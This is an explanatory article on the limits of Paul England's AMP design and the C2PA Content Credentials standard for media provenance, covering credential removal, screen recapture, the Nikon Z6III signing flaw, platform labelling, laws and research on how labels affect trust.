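# Limits and criticisms of Paul England's provenance approach to AI disinformation

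## What England and his co-authors proposed, and the limits they stated

Provenance is information about where a picture, recording or video came from and how people or software have changed it since. Engineers have proposed using it against AI disinformation. Publishers would attach a cryptographically signed record to the media they made, and viewers' software would check that record. Paul England, a security researcher at Microsoft, is first author of an early design of this kind, Authentication of Media via Provenance (AMP), which he and eighteen colleagues described in 2020. Ideas from AMP went into the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which camera makers, software companies and AI developers now use. Critics doubt the security and reach of such records, and some worry about what the records could reveal about the people who make them.

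England's background is in hardware security. The Trusted Computing Group (2022), an industry standards body, credited him with bringing the idea of attestation into the first specification of the Trusted Platform Module, a security processor for computers. Attestation lets one machine prove to another what software it is running. England moved into media work through Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who described how this happened on Microsoft's blog in 2021. At Davos in 2019, Horvitz had watched deepfakes with the director of a news organisation, who asked what anyone could do about them. Horvitz then recruited England and three other researchers to work on a "glass-to-glass" problem. He asked them whether a system could guarantee that the light hitting a camera's sensor matched the pixels on a viewer's screen, and give each file a pass or a fail depending on whether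 anyone had altered it beyond normal post-production.

### The case against relying on detection

England, Malvar and colleagues (2020), in *AMP*, accepted that software for detecting fake video might help for a while but thought it "destined to fail" as generators improved. One detector they cite, from 2018, looked for faces that did not blink, because the deepfakes of the time often didn't. Detectors that rely on such flaws stop working once forgers learn about them.

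In *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing*, Aythora, Burke-Agüero, England and colleagues from Microsoft and three news organisations explained why releasing a good detector also helps to train better fakes. In a generative adversarial network, one program makes fakes, a second tries to detect them, and the first uses the results to improve. A forger can use any detector they can run as the second program. The paper also judged media education effective, but warned that teaching audiences to be more sceptical works against the trust that news organisations have spent decades building.

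A signature's strength doesn't depend on how a picture looks. Even a forger with a perfect video generator cannot sign as the BBC without the BBC's key. England and his co-authors therefore proposed that trusted sources prove what is theirs, rather than that anyone try to detect fakes. Viewers would then judge the material by what they already knew of the source. Because the honest sources do the work, this approach doesn't need forgers to cooperate.

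That part of the argument has held up well, but the forecast about detectors has held up only in part. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, published six years later, Young, Vaughan, England and nine colleagues (2026) speculate that proprietary detectors could reach about 95% accuracy on known generators if nobody has altered the file to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors fell below 70% precision on hard benchmarks, and attacks that in some cases pushed the share of deepfakes caught below 30%. They think detectors can never be fully reliable, and that the more people trust a good detector, the more damage its remaining misses do. Yet they keep detection as a last resort, and as the main defence against people who misuse open-source models, whose malicious output will carry no provenance record.

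### AMP, followed through one news video

Suppose a broadcaster wants to publish a ten-minute report. It first encodes the video at several quality levels, since a phone on a weak signal and a large television need different files. It gives the report an identifier and hides it in the files as a watermark, a faint noise-like pattern. Watermarking alters the files, so it has to happen before the next step, which depends on them staying unchanged.

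That step is hashing, which uses a fixed formula to compute a short value, called a hash, from a file. AMP uses SHA-256, which always gives a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If the broadcaster hashed only the whole file, viewers would have to download all of it before checking any of it, so AMP cuts the video into chunks and hashes each one. With ten-second chunks, the length England and colleagues use in their estimates, the report has sixty chunks per version.

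Long videos produce long lists of hashes, which AMP can condense using a Merkle tree, a pyramid of hashes of hashes. For example, a clip might have eight chunks with hashes h1 to h8. Software hashes neighbouring pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), and then hashes pairs of the results, so that h1234 = H(h12, h34). The broadcaster then needs to publish only h1234 and h5678. To check the first chunk, a player computes h1 from the video, takes h2 and h34 from extra data in the stream, and uses them to compute h12 and then h1234. If the result matches the published h1234, nobody has altered the chunk, and playback can start without the rest of the file.

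The broadcaster puts the hashes into a manifest, together with its name and the title of the work, and signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has edited the manifest since it was signed. Viewers also need to know whose public key it is, so an authority checks the broadcaster's identity and signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to the broadcaster. AMP uses X.509 certificates, the same kind that secure websites use. In the authors' sketch, an alliance of media organisations certifies each broadcaster, and each broadcaster can certify its own bureaus or even individual reporters.

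Next the broadcaster registers the manifest's hash and a copyright line on a ledger, a shared record run by a consortium that no single member can alter without detection. The broadcaster gets a receipt, which anyone can verify later without contacting the ledger. Entries are permanent, so a publisher who wants to withdraw a manifest has to add a revocation. England and colleagues saw the copyright line as a basis for legal action against people who register misleading manifests. They expected up to a billion entries a day, or nearly 11,600 a second, and the slowest configuration they tested handled about 30,000 a second.

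The full manifest goes into a searchable database. Sites such as YouTube deliver video without a manifest, so a browser finds the right one by searching the database for the hash of a chunk. In the longer term, the authors wanted media files to carry their own manifests, which would require changes to media and browser standards. They estimated that a year's index for the original videos alone would take 1.4 terabytes and fit on one machine, assuming 10,000 publishers who each upload a hundred ten-minute clips a day. They also assumed a hundred versions of each video, which would bring the index to about 140 terabytes, though it could easily be split across machines.

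On the viewer's side, a browser extension cuts the incoming video at the same boundaries, hashes the chunks and looks up the manifest. It then checks the publisher's signature and the ledger receipt. If everything matches, the extension shows a green tick, which the viewer can click to see the publication details. This process was clumsy in the prototype because the extension had to download a second copy of the video to get the chunk boundaries right.

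If the lookup finds nothing, the player can search for the watermark, which contains the identifier, the publisher's web address and a signature over both. The player can then use these to check the media with the publisher. The watermark should survive ordinary compression but disappear under heavier edits such as a face swap, which is why England and his co-authors call it fragile.

### From news publishers to cameras and AI generators

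AMP covered the stretch from publisher to viewer. The publisher vouched, under its own editorial standards, for whatever happened earlier, in the camera or the edit suite. Project Origin had the same scope. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times and Microsoft set up this alliance in 2020, after learning through meetings at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit forum, that they were working separately on the same problem. AMP became its technical platform. Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which worked on the earlier stages, from the camera to the editor.

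In February 2021 Microsoft and the BBC joined Adobe, Arm, Intel and the photo-verification company Truepic to found C2PA, which would draw on both efforts to create a single open standard. Project Origin's technical specification is now part of C2PA, according to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*, while the news-specific work moved to the International Press Telecommunications Council, which keeps a list of verified news publishers.

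Records that follow the C2PA standard are called Content Credentials. Each manifest contains a set of statements, a claim that ties them to the signer, and a signature (C2PA, 2025). Two of the statements are required. One describes what the signer did to the file, such as creating, editing or publishing it, and the other is a hash that binds the manifest to the media. A manifest can also point back to "ingredients", such as a source photograph, a clip inside a longer video or the prompt typed into an AI generator. Software called a validator checks the signature and the hash, and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list. A time stamp from a trusted authority shows that the manifest existed by a certain date, which is part of what AMP's ledger receipt does.

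The change of scope matters more than the format changes. Under AMP the signer was a news organisation, and viewers could judge whether to trust it. Under C2PA the signer may be a camera, an editing program or an image generator that labels its own output as synthetic. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon among recent products with the standard built in. Few people have a view on whether a camera's signing software is trustworthy, and they would need to know how hard it is to tamper with. C2PA's response is a conformance programme that assesses products against security requirements and has certificate issuers record a security level in each certificate.

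Labels for AI output also work only if the people who build and run the generators cooperate, a dependence that the 2020 design had avoided.

### What a valid signature proves

A signature that passes every check shows that the holder of a particular key, identified by a certificate, signed the manifest and that the hashed media has not changed since. Everything else in the manifest is the signer's unverified claim. If a broadcaster signs footage of an explosion but gives the wrong city in the title, the footage still passes every check. So does a staged scene that a reporter filmed in good faith.

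England and his co-authors have consistently limited what they claim for provenance. Young and colleagues write that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true" and that belief in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. Aythora and colleagues describe a news organisation's trustworthiness as "an input to the system", which the system protects in transit but does not create. C2PA also disclaims any judgement on whether the provenance information is true.

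Microsoft's public explanation was looser. It stated in the technical pages of *Project Origin* that knowing the source of a news item lets a consumer know that it meets the publisher's editorial standards. Strictly, knowing the source only tells the consumer that the publisher released the item. A hash cannot show whether the publisher followed its standards in that case.

A signature directly addresses one kind of disinformation, impersonation. Aythora and colleagues worried most about fakes that use a real broadcaster's logo, presenters and studio set. A forger who copies all of these still cannot copy the broadcaster's signing key.

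### The limits in the AMP papers

England and colleagues state that AMP does not detect fake media. The browser extension shows neither a tick nor a warning for an unregistered video, whether a forger or an honest amateur made it. If someone edits a signed video, AMP can reveal that the file no longer matches its manifest, but it does not prevent the edit.

Re-encoding is a harder problem because it happens to almost everything online. Content distribution networks, which store copies of media around the world, routinely recompress video to suit the viewer's connection. The picture looks the same, but the bits change, so the hashes no longer match. AMP's remedy is a second manifest, called a "transformation manifest", in which the network points to the original and signs a claim that the new file derives from it. AMP does not check that claim. The authors concede that the new file might be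 unrelated to the original, and that a rogue network could register a malicious video as a faithful version of someone else's report.

England and his co-authors suggest terms of service and rules in the viewer's software about whose claims to accept. A signed claim at least leaves a trail that others can challenge, but how to resolve a challenge is outside the scope of their work. Horvitz had wanted a file to pass or fail depending on whether the changes to it were acceptable. An exact hash can show that a file has changed but not whether the change matters, so in AMP whoever signs the transformation manifest makes that judgement.

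The authors wrote that AMP could succeed only as a widely adopted industry standard. Publishers have to sign manifests, distributors have to preserve them or sign new ones, and browsers and players have to check them. The authors expected it to take years before most online media had manifests. Microsoft similarly wrote on its *Project Origin* page that the C2PA standard "will only work when it's widely adopted".

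When England, Malvar and colleagues published a revised *AMP* at a conference in 2021, they added a threat model, which assumes that the computers of legitimate publishers, distributors and viewers are secure and that nobody has compromised AMP's own web service. Later in the paper, they list malware on those machines among the ways to attack the system, along with stolen signing keys and flaws in the protected area of Intel processors that the ledger relies on. They also report that they had built the watermark only for sound, and left pictures and video to future research. The guarantee therefore depends on good security at every organisation that holds a key. A thief with a broadcaster's signing key could publish a fabricated bulletin under its name, and viewers would see a green tick until someone noticed and revoked the certificate.

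## How credentials are removed, and how valid ones can mislead

A C2PA manifest usually sits inside the media file, next to the picture or sound data. When a program re-encodes a photo or converts it to another format, it decodes the pixels and writes them to a new file. The manifest is lost unless the developer wrote code to copy it. Even then, the old manifest's hash doesn't match the new file, so the program has to sign a new manifest that lists the old one as an ingredient. A screenshot has no manifest because the device saves the pixels on display as a new picture.

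Young and colleagues describe removal as easy for ordinary users as well as for attackers. C2PA acknowledges in the *Security Considerations* for version 2.0 of its standard that the design offers no protection against someone removing a manifest completely. If a file has no manifest, validators have nothing to check. They do catch partial removal, because when someone deletes one statement from a manifest, the hashes in the signed claim no longer match what is left. They also catch a manifest that someone has copied from one picture to another.

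England and colleagues stress that AMP identifies who produced a video and does not control who may watch it. Removing credentials is therefore less serious for AMP than for a copy-protection system, which fails once there is a single unprotected copy, because that copy is as good to watch as the original. Someone who strips the BBC's manifest from a report still can't sign anything as the BBC. Labels on AI output are more vulnerable because, unlike a broadcaster, someone who makes a fake with a commercial image generator wants the manifest gone and can remove it by taking a screenshot.

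### Filming a screen

Even if every program preserved manifests, someone could still play media on a screen or through a speaker and record it again, a gap known as the analog hole. An ordinary phone filming a signed broadcast makes a new, unsigned recording. The problem is more serious when the recording device signs its output, because a signing camera pointed at a good screen will produce a valid record of whatever fake the screen is showing. C2PA gives the example of a photo of a high-definition television, which would be "technically valid and realistic" but would lead viewers to assume they were looking at a real event.

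The manifest in such a case contains no false statement, since light from the screen did reach the sensor. The file would even pass the glass-to-glass test that Horvitz set for England's team, because the viewer's pixels match what the camera recorded.

AMP was less exposed to misleading but valid credentials than camera signing is. A publisher's signature shows that the publisher released the item, and viewers rely on its staff to have asked where the footage came from. If the staff are fooled, the signature is still accurate, and the publisher is accountable for the mistake. A signing camera can sign a picture without anyone looking at it first, and a forger can buy such a camera but not the BBC's signing key. Viewers will probably take the camera's signature to mean that the scene happened, which the camera cannot verify.

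Researchers have tried to build cameras that can detect when they are filming a screen. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, reached about 95% accuracy on an iPhone but only 74% on a Samsung phone. Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, created signed fake photos that fooled both recapture detectors and deepfake detectors. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (2026) proposed using the dual-pixel sensors already in many phones, which give two slightly different views of a scene. Software estimates depth from the two views and checks whether it is consistent with the picture. In the paper's experiments, this method caught every recaptured image and rejected no genuine ones.

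That result is promising, but earlier detectors also looked good until someone attacked them. England and his co-authors chose signatures partly to avoid the contest between forgers and detectors, and recapture detection restarts it inside the camera.

### The Nikon Z6 III

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera through a firmware update, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that he could use the camera's multiple-exposure mode to bypass the authenticity check, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. He first obtained valid credentials for a picture from a camera that had no signing certificate. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after releasing the firmware, and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors'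 *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reprinted the company's notice.

Horshack then got the camera to sign an entirely AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the signed image was an exact digital copy of the AI image and not a photo of a screen, so there would have been no signs of recapture to detect. The camera signed the image without checking that its own sensor had taken it, so nobody had to steal the key or break the cryptography.

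After Nikon suspended the service, cameras that already held a certificate could still sign photos as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud. Nikon therefore told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, which also invalidated the credentials on honest early users' genuine photos. Even then, the available checking tools accepted Horshack's fakes unless the user changed a setting to make them check for revoked certificates.

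The problem lasted well into the next year. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested one of the signed AI images with two validators that C2PA lists as conforming to its standard. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid, the other reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (They date the revocation to November 2025, but Nikon announced it in September.) C2PA had made revocation checks optional to protect viewers' privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues think this was a mistake because a system that doesn't check for revoked certificates can't recover from a compromised key.

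Nikon's service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). That January, Young and colleagues had listed the Z6III among recent cameras with C2PA built in, without mentioning the suspension.

### False and misleading claims under valid signatures

A stolen key does more damage than a flaw in one camera model, because the thief can sign anything until the owner revokes the certificate and viewers' software receives the revocation. According to C2PA's threat list, however, the thief can impersonate only the key's owner. If the certificate cannot be revoked, C2PA may have to drop its issuer from the trust list, which would invalidate all the legitimate manifests that depend on that issuer.

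Some details in a manifest can be changed without any key. Golaszewski and colleagues found that nothing in the signed data refers to the trusted time stamp, so someone can replace it with a later one and validators won't detect the change. AMP's ledger would have kept the earlier entry, and England and colleagues suggested that viewers' software might accept only the oldest manifest for an item. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's location out of the hash so that people can remove it later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photo, and a conforming validator displayed the false location.

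A signer can also mislead by leaving something out. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, and hid a 256-bit watermark in each to mark it as AI-made. They prepared two signed versions of every image. One version's manifest recorded that an AI model had created the picture. The other's recorded only that someone had edited the picture in a photo program, and omitted the field that would have disclosed the AI origin. They read the C2PA specification as permitting this omission.

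All 500 images with the misleading manifest passed the signature check, even though their watermarks still identified them as synthetic. Nemecek and colleagues call this contradiction an "Integrity Clash". The public Content Credentials Verify website doesn't look for watermarks, so it described the same picture as AI-generated or as edited by a person, depending on which manifest was attached.

The watermark was hard to lose by accident. The decoder recovered 99.9% of its bits on average, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the researchers counted anything above 75% as a detection. When they compressed, cropped or simulated a screenshot of the images before signing them, the worst image still scored 90.2%. They also tested a simple remedy, a rule that flags any conflict between the manifest and the watermark. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly: 500 with no watermark or manifest,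 500 with only a watermark, 500 with each kind of manifest, and 500 for each of the three alterations.

That perfect score is limited evidence, because the researchers constructed every case themselves and used one unusually robust watermark. They also signed with their own certificate, so the Verify website displayed a warning about an unrecognised issuer. They argue that an ordinary editing program with a trusted certificate would produce the same contradiction without the warning, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The rule doesn't help if a forger removes the watermark first, because only the false manifest remains.

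Young and colleagues are most concerned about reversal attacks, which use provenance signals to make authentic media look synthetic, or the reverse. An attack on authentic media may not require a false claim. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo of a police beating, and the tool accurately records that AI modified the picture. If a platform reduces that record to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss the beating as invented.

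Their remedy is to show viewers a thumbnail of the original and mark the edited area, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. They admit that a social media feed may not have room for this. Nemecek's rule could also cast doubt on real pictures, because someone could add a forged AI watermark to a genuine signed photo, which would make the rule report a conflict.

### Getting a lost manifest back

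AMP's answers to removal were its searchable database of chunk hashes and, if that failed, its watermark.

The database needs more space than the AMP paper states. England and colleagues give 1.4 terabytes for "all known chunks", but at 64 bytes per entry, that covers only the 22 billion chunks of the original videos. With re-encoded copies there are 2.2 trillion chunks, which need about 140 terabytes. The larger figure matters here because a viewer usually receives a re-encoded copy, and the player has to find that copy's hash. A large company could still afford that much storage. A harder problem is that the database contains only the copies that someone has registered, and people who take screenshots don't register them.

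AMP's watermark could survive where the hash did not, but anyone could read it without a secret key. This makes it easier for viewers' software to use, but it also helps forgers. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn how a watermark works by repeatedly testing files against a public detector, and they recommend using several watermarks or unique keys before opening a detector to the public. They also say that moving a watermark from one picture to another is difficult but possible. The detector would then find a genuine identifier that belongs to a different picture.

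Their 2026 report therefore treats the watermark as a way to find the manifest, not as proof in itself. They imagine a secure cloud service that signs each file, watermarks it and stores its fingerprint, an approximate hash that stays the same after small changes. Both the watermark and the fingerprint point to a stored copy of the manifest. They count 60 possible combinations of results when a validator checks the manifest, watermark and fingerprint, including errors such as a database that doesn't respond. Twenty of these give high confidence that the file is the one the service signed.

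| Manifest in the file | Combinations | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 22 | 2 |
| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 |
| Present, and its hash matches | 16 | 16 |

These figures count cases and don't represent a one-in-three chance of success. Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no usable result until more people adopt C2PA. The sixteen cases in the last row are all a single route, because once the manifest's hash matches, the other two checks make no difference. The remaining four cases are the only other route, in which the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose exact hash matches the file. In practice, this means someone has removed or replaced the manifest without changing any of the hashed media.

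Typically, when someone uploads a watermarked photo to a platform, the platform compresses it and drops the manifest. A validator can use the watermark to retrieve the stored manifest, which lists the signer and the date, but the compressed photo's hash won't match the one in the manifest. The fingerprint may still match, but a fingerprint that tolerates compression may also miss a changed number on a placard. The validator has probably found the right record, but it can't determine whether anyone altered the picture in a way that matters.

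Young and colleagues rate this as low confidence and recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, leaving the rest to forensic investigators. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid misleading people, but it means that watermark recovery does little for the public in the most common case, which AMP had already identified as a problem in 2020. Recovery would be unnecessary if the platform checked the original upload and signed a new manifest for its compressed copy, but that depends on the platform's cooperation.

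### Securing the devices that sign

Both high-confidence routes also assume that signing took place in a well-guarded data centre. Young and colleagues concede that conventional offline devices can't offer the same assurance. The owner of a PC usually has administrator rights and can alter any program on it, including the one that writes manifests. A security chip can stop a thief from copying the signing key, but does little to stop an unauthorised program on the same machine from using it. A manifest from such a machine may therefore pass every check and still give a false origin for the file.

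Phones are easier to secure. Android and iOS protect apps from one another and from the phone's owner. They can also use attestation, a technique England had earlier helped bring to PCs, to show that nobody has modified the signing software.

For cameras and other devices, the report recommends secure enclaves, which are protected areas of the hardware that run the signing code in isolation from the rest of the system. But an enclave protects only what happens inside it, not the image on its way there from the sensor. C2PA's threat list includes an attacker who inserts false data between a camera's lens and its processor. An enclave alone would probably not have prevented Nikon's problem either, since the flaw was in what the camera accepted for signing.

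Young and colleagues also rely on the security levels that certificates carry under version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, which let a validator treat a cloud service differently from a cheap camera. They want tools to show manifests from offline devices but discourage people from trusting weak manifests too much. Nobody has settled how to do this, and Young and colleagues fear that each platform will choose its own method and confuse viewers.

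The levels are only as reliable as the process that assigns them. Young and colleagues describe C2PA's conformance programme as a transparent, industry-wide assurance process. Golaszewski and colleagues counter that certification depends largely on what companies report about their own products, that nobody examines the source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. The two conforming validators disagreed about Nikon's revoked certificate, which supports at least the complaint about validators. Golaszewski and colleagues credit C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro with adopting some of their suggestions, but found that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

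Young and colleagues think the most capable attackers (states and organised criminals) will be able to remove or undermine manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, even where companies use the best available versions of all three.

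## Real media without credentials, and whether it will be distrusted

Most online media never had credentials, so a fake without them doesn't stand out. England and colleagues called this the "content gap" in 2020 and expected it to be the biggest obstacle to AMP's adoption. But as credentials spread, viewers may also start to disbelieve genuine recordings that lack them.

In *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (March 2025), WITNESS, an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video, warned of a split between media with verifiable provenance and media without it. Viewers might trust one journalist's picture and reject another's only because the second had no access to signing tools. Courts might dismiss evidence of abuses because it had no cryptographic metadata.

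### Media that nobody will sign

Some of the gap is permanent because anyone who runs an open-source image generator on their own computer can change its code, including any part that labels the output. WITNESS points out that the C2PA standard doesn't work with tools that give users this access. Such tools are also getting easier to run. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein, an open-weight model that makes 4K images on a home graphics card with 8 GB of memory, according to gen-ai.news (2026).

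Old recordings will also never have credentials from the time they were made. A broadcaster can sign its archive today, but the signature shows only that the broadcaster now vouches for the footage, not that a camera recorded it in 1995. The same limit applies to new recordings from the many phones and cameras that can't sign them.

### Adoption by late 2026

Signing has spread furthest among expensive cameras. Sony's PXW-Z300, released in 2025, was the first camcorder to support C2PA, and Sony has since added video signing to some of its mirrorless and cinema cameras. The columnist 小寺 (Kodera, 2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* that broadcasters now receive a growing number of photos with credentials. Video is harder for them because the specialised programs newsrooms use to edit it do not support the standard, though Adobe Premiere does. A station's video servers and encoders would also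 need to support it.

Kodera was writing about a summit that the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union held in Tokyo on 13 October 2026, which covered subjects including the disinformation Ukraine's public broadcaster has faced during the war. Kodera argues that the purpose of C2PA has shifted. People once hoped it would expose fakes, but the practical problem now is how to sign real media. He lists tasks for broadcasters, including signing at capture, requiring C2PA support when they buy equipment, and measuring how many credentials survive their workflow.

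Google's Pixel 10 signs photos to the C2PA standard, but Apple has chosen a different system. Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image in September on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. When the photographer switches to a special mode, the camera restarts and its sensor signs the raw pixel data before any other part of the phone can change it. Time stamps from Apple set the earliest and latest times the photo could have been taken. If the photographer later wants a viewable version, Apple's servers check the signature, process the raw data and sign the result.

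Apple objects that C2PA devices attach the metadata after capture, so a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can falsify the record without the viewer noticing. The Nikon case supports this, since the Z6III signed an image that its sensor had never recorded. Signing at the sensor should prevent that attack, but it doesn't prevent someone from photographing a screen, as developers objected in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sam Gregory of WITNESS, who worked on C2PA's assessment of possible harms, welcomed the design but noted in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographed screens.

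Coverage is limited mainly because the photographer has to turn the mode on before taking the picture. Few people who suddenly witness a shooting will do that, so most iPhone photos will probably remain unsigned.

Few figures exist for how much media has credentials. The company Uravation found C2PA data in 5.8% of 31,734 checks made with its AI-image checker, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%* (2026). In 87.3% of checks, it found no record of AI generation, capture or editing. People submit images to a checker because they are curious or suspicious about them, so this isn't a random sample of the internet. Some of the 5.8% were also accurately labeled AI images, so the figure is weak evidence of how many genuine photos are signed.

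### What platforms show

Credentials can help viewers only if platforms keep or display them. In October 2025, for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), a reporter uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora. Its credentials recorded that AI had made it, but all eight platforms removed them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open, and its wording ("Altered or synthetic content") didn't mention AI. The Post also found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark.

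That was a single video, but in the same month the online publication Indicator published results for 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 |
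|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) pointed out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, which helps to explain the remaining failures. Those three platforms missed only content made with Google's or Meta's tools. Meta's generator apparently attached no Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. It used a simpler metadata field, which Instagram recognised in some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

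Platforms that label AI content do so in different ways. Young and colleagues compared how several of them displayed a single AI image with credentials dated February 2026. LinkedIn showed the Content Credentials icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader chose to disclose that the image was AI-made, which a forger wouldn't do.

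YouTube has since moved away from relying on uploaders to label AI videos. In May 2026 it began to detect and label photorealistic AI videos itself, and it makes the label permanent if C2PA metadata confirms that AI made the video (The Next Web, *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, but Gutelle (2026) doubted that labels could do much to reduce the volume of AI video while TikTok makes it profitable to post.

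All these tests used AI-made media, but a photojournalist needs to know whether a signed, genuine photo still has its credentials when people see it. A better labelling score doesn't mean that a platform keeps credentials, because the platform can read a manifest, display an "AI" label and then discard the manifest. The Post's result suggests that in October 2025 a genuine signed video would have reached viewers without its credentials on all eight platforms.

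### What the law requires, and when

Several governments have stopped relying on voluntary adoption. The dates below are from Young and colleagues in January 2026, when California was still amending its AI Transparency Act and the EU was drafting the code of practice for complying with its AI Act.

| Law | Who must act | Duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act | AI generator providers | Put a hidden disclosure in all output, offer a visible one and provide a public checking tool | August 2026 |
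| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detect, keep and display provenance data that follows widely adopted standards | January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Sites that host AI generators | Not knowingly offer generators that leave out the disclosure | January 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer users the option of adding provenance data | January 2028 |
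| EU AI Act | AI generator providers | Mark output so that machines can detect it as AI-made | August 2026 |

The EU can fine companies up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires providers to disclose AI output. China forbids people to delete or hide labels on AI output.

These laws mostly concern AI output. California's rule for hosting sites could make open-source generators without labels harder to find, but it wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. The duties that matter for genuine media fall on platforms and device makers. From 2027, signed photos should keep their signatures on platforms that comply. The device rule covers only products made for sale in California from 2028, and it requires makers to offer an option that users may leave off.

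Young and colleagues object that California's wording may also oblige platforms to show insecure data. Ordinary cameras write the date and place into a photo using a widely adopted standard too, but nobody signs this data, and anyone can edit it with free software. A platform that displayed it beside signed credentials could make a false date look official. They also think California's demand for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" is not technically feasible.

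### Evidence on how labels change belief

Researchers have studied warnings and AI labels more than credentials, and not all of the results support WITNESS's fear. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which only some items carried a credibility warning. Participants found the items without a warning more believable, an "implied truth effect" that persisted even after the researchers explained how they had chosen what to label. The warnings had modest effects. If AI labels work the same way, patchy labelling could make unlabelled fakes more convincing.

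Credentials might have the opposite effect to warnings. If a warning on some items makes the rest look better, a tick of approval on some could make the rest look worse. This is an argument by symmetry, which the experiments on warnings didn't test.

In an older experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in the same paper, people saw identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans but attributed either to a person or to AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of both. Social media users now have good reason to expect a mixture, so they may pay more attention to any sign of origin than people did a few years ago. But the profiles were text, and a missing credential is a weaker signal than an explicit statement that AI wrote something.

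Honest disclosure of AI use can also reduce trust in genuine media. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels on images, cites research in which such labels reduced trust in headlines, even true ones, because readers assumed AI had written the whole text. A photographer who used an AI tool to remove dust from a genuine picture might reasonably conclude that people would believe the picture more readily without credentials than with an accurate record of the edit.

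Young and colleagues say more research is needed on how people respond to a mix of signed and unsigned media. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that the wording and placement of labels and the treatment of missing credentials all affect what viewers conclude. WITNESS's warning is plausible on this evidence, but the size of the effect is unknown and probably depends heavily on design choices that platforms haven't yet made.

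### When to tell viewers that credentials are missing

In 2020, England and his co-authors proposed that while few items had manifests, viewers' software should show a message only when it had something useful to report. This is why AMP's browser icon stayed blank for a video it couldn't authenticate. They thought it "would become prudent" to report that some items lacked authentication once most of the media people consume had it.

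The 2026 report gives similar advice more cautiously. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results at first, but they expect people to grow more sceptical of media without provenance as credentials become common. Tools might then start to display a result such as "provenance cannot be asserted". Young and colleagues cite WITNESS's warning and give the example of citizens who film atrocities without access to provenance tools. In such cases, they write, people may need contextual or forensic evidence to judge the recording.

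Christian Paquin, one of the report's twelve authors, compares the change with the web's move from HTTP to HTTPS, the encrypted protocol for delivering web pages. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) imagines platforms flagging or prioritising media with a verified origin in the same way. Browsers first marked secure sites with a padlock, which AMP's designers also took as their model. Once most sites had switched to HTTPS, browsers began to warn people about the rest.

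The comparison supports introducing warnings in stages. But a website owner can remove a warning by installing a free certificate, while someone who filmed a police shooting on an old phone can't go back and sign the video at the moment of capture.

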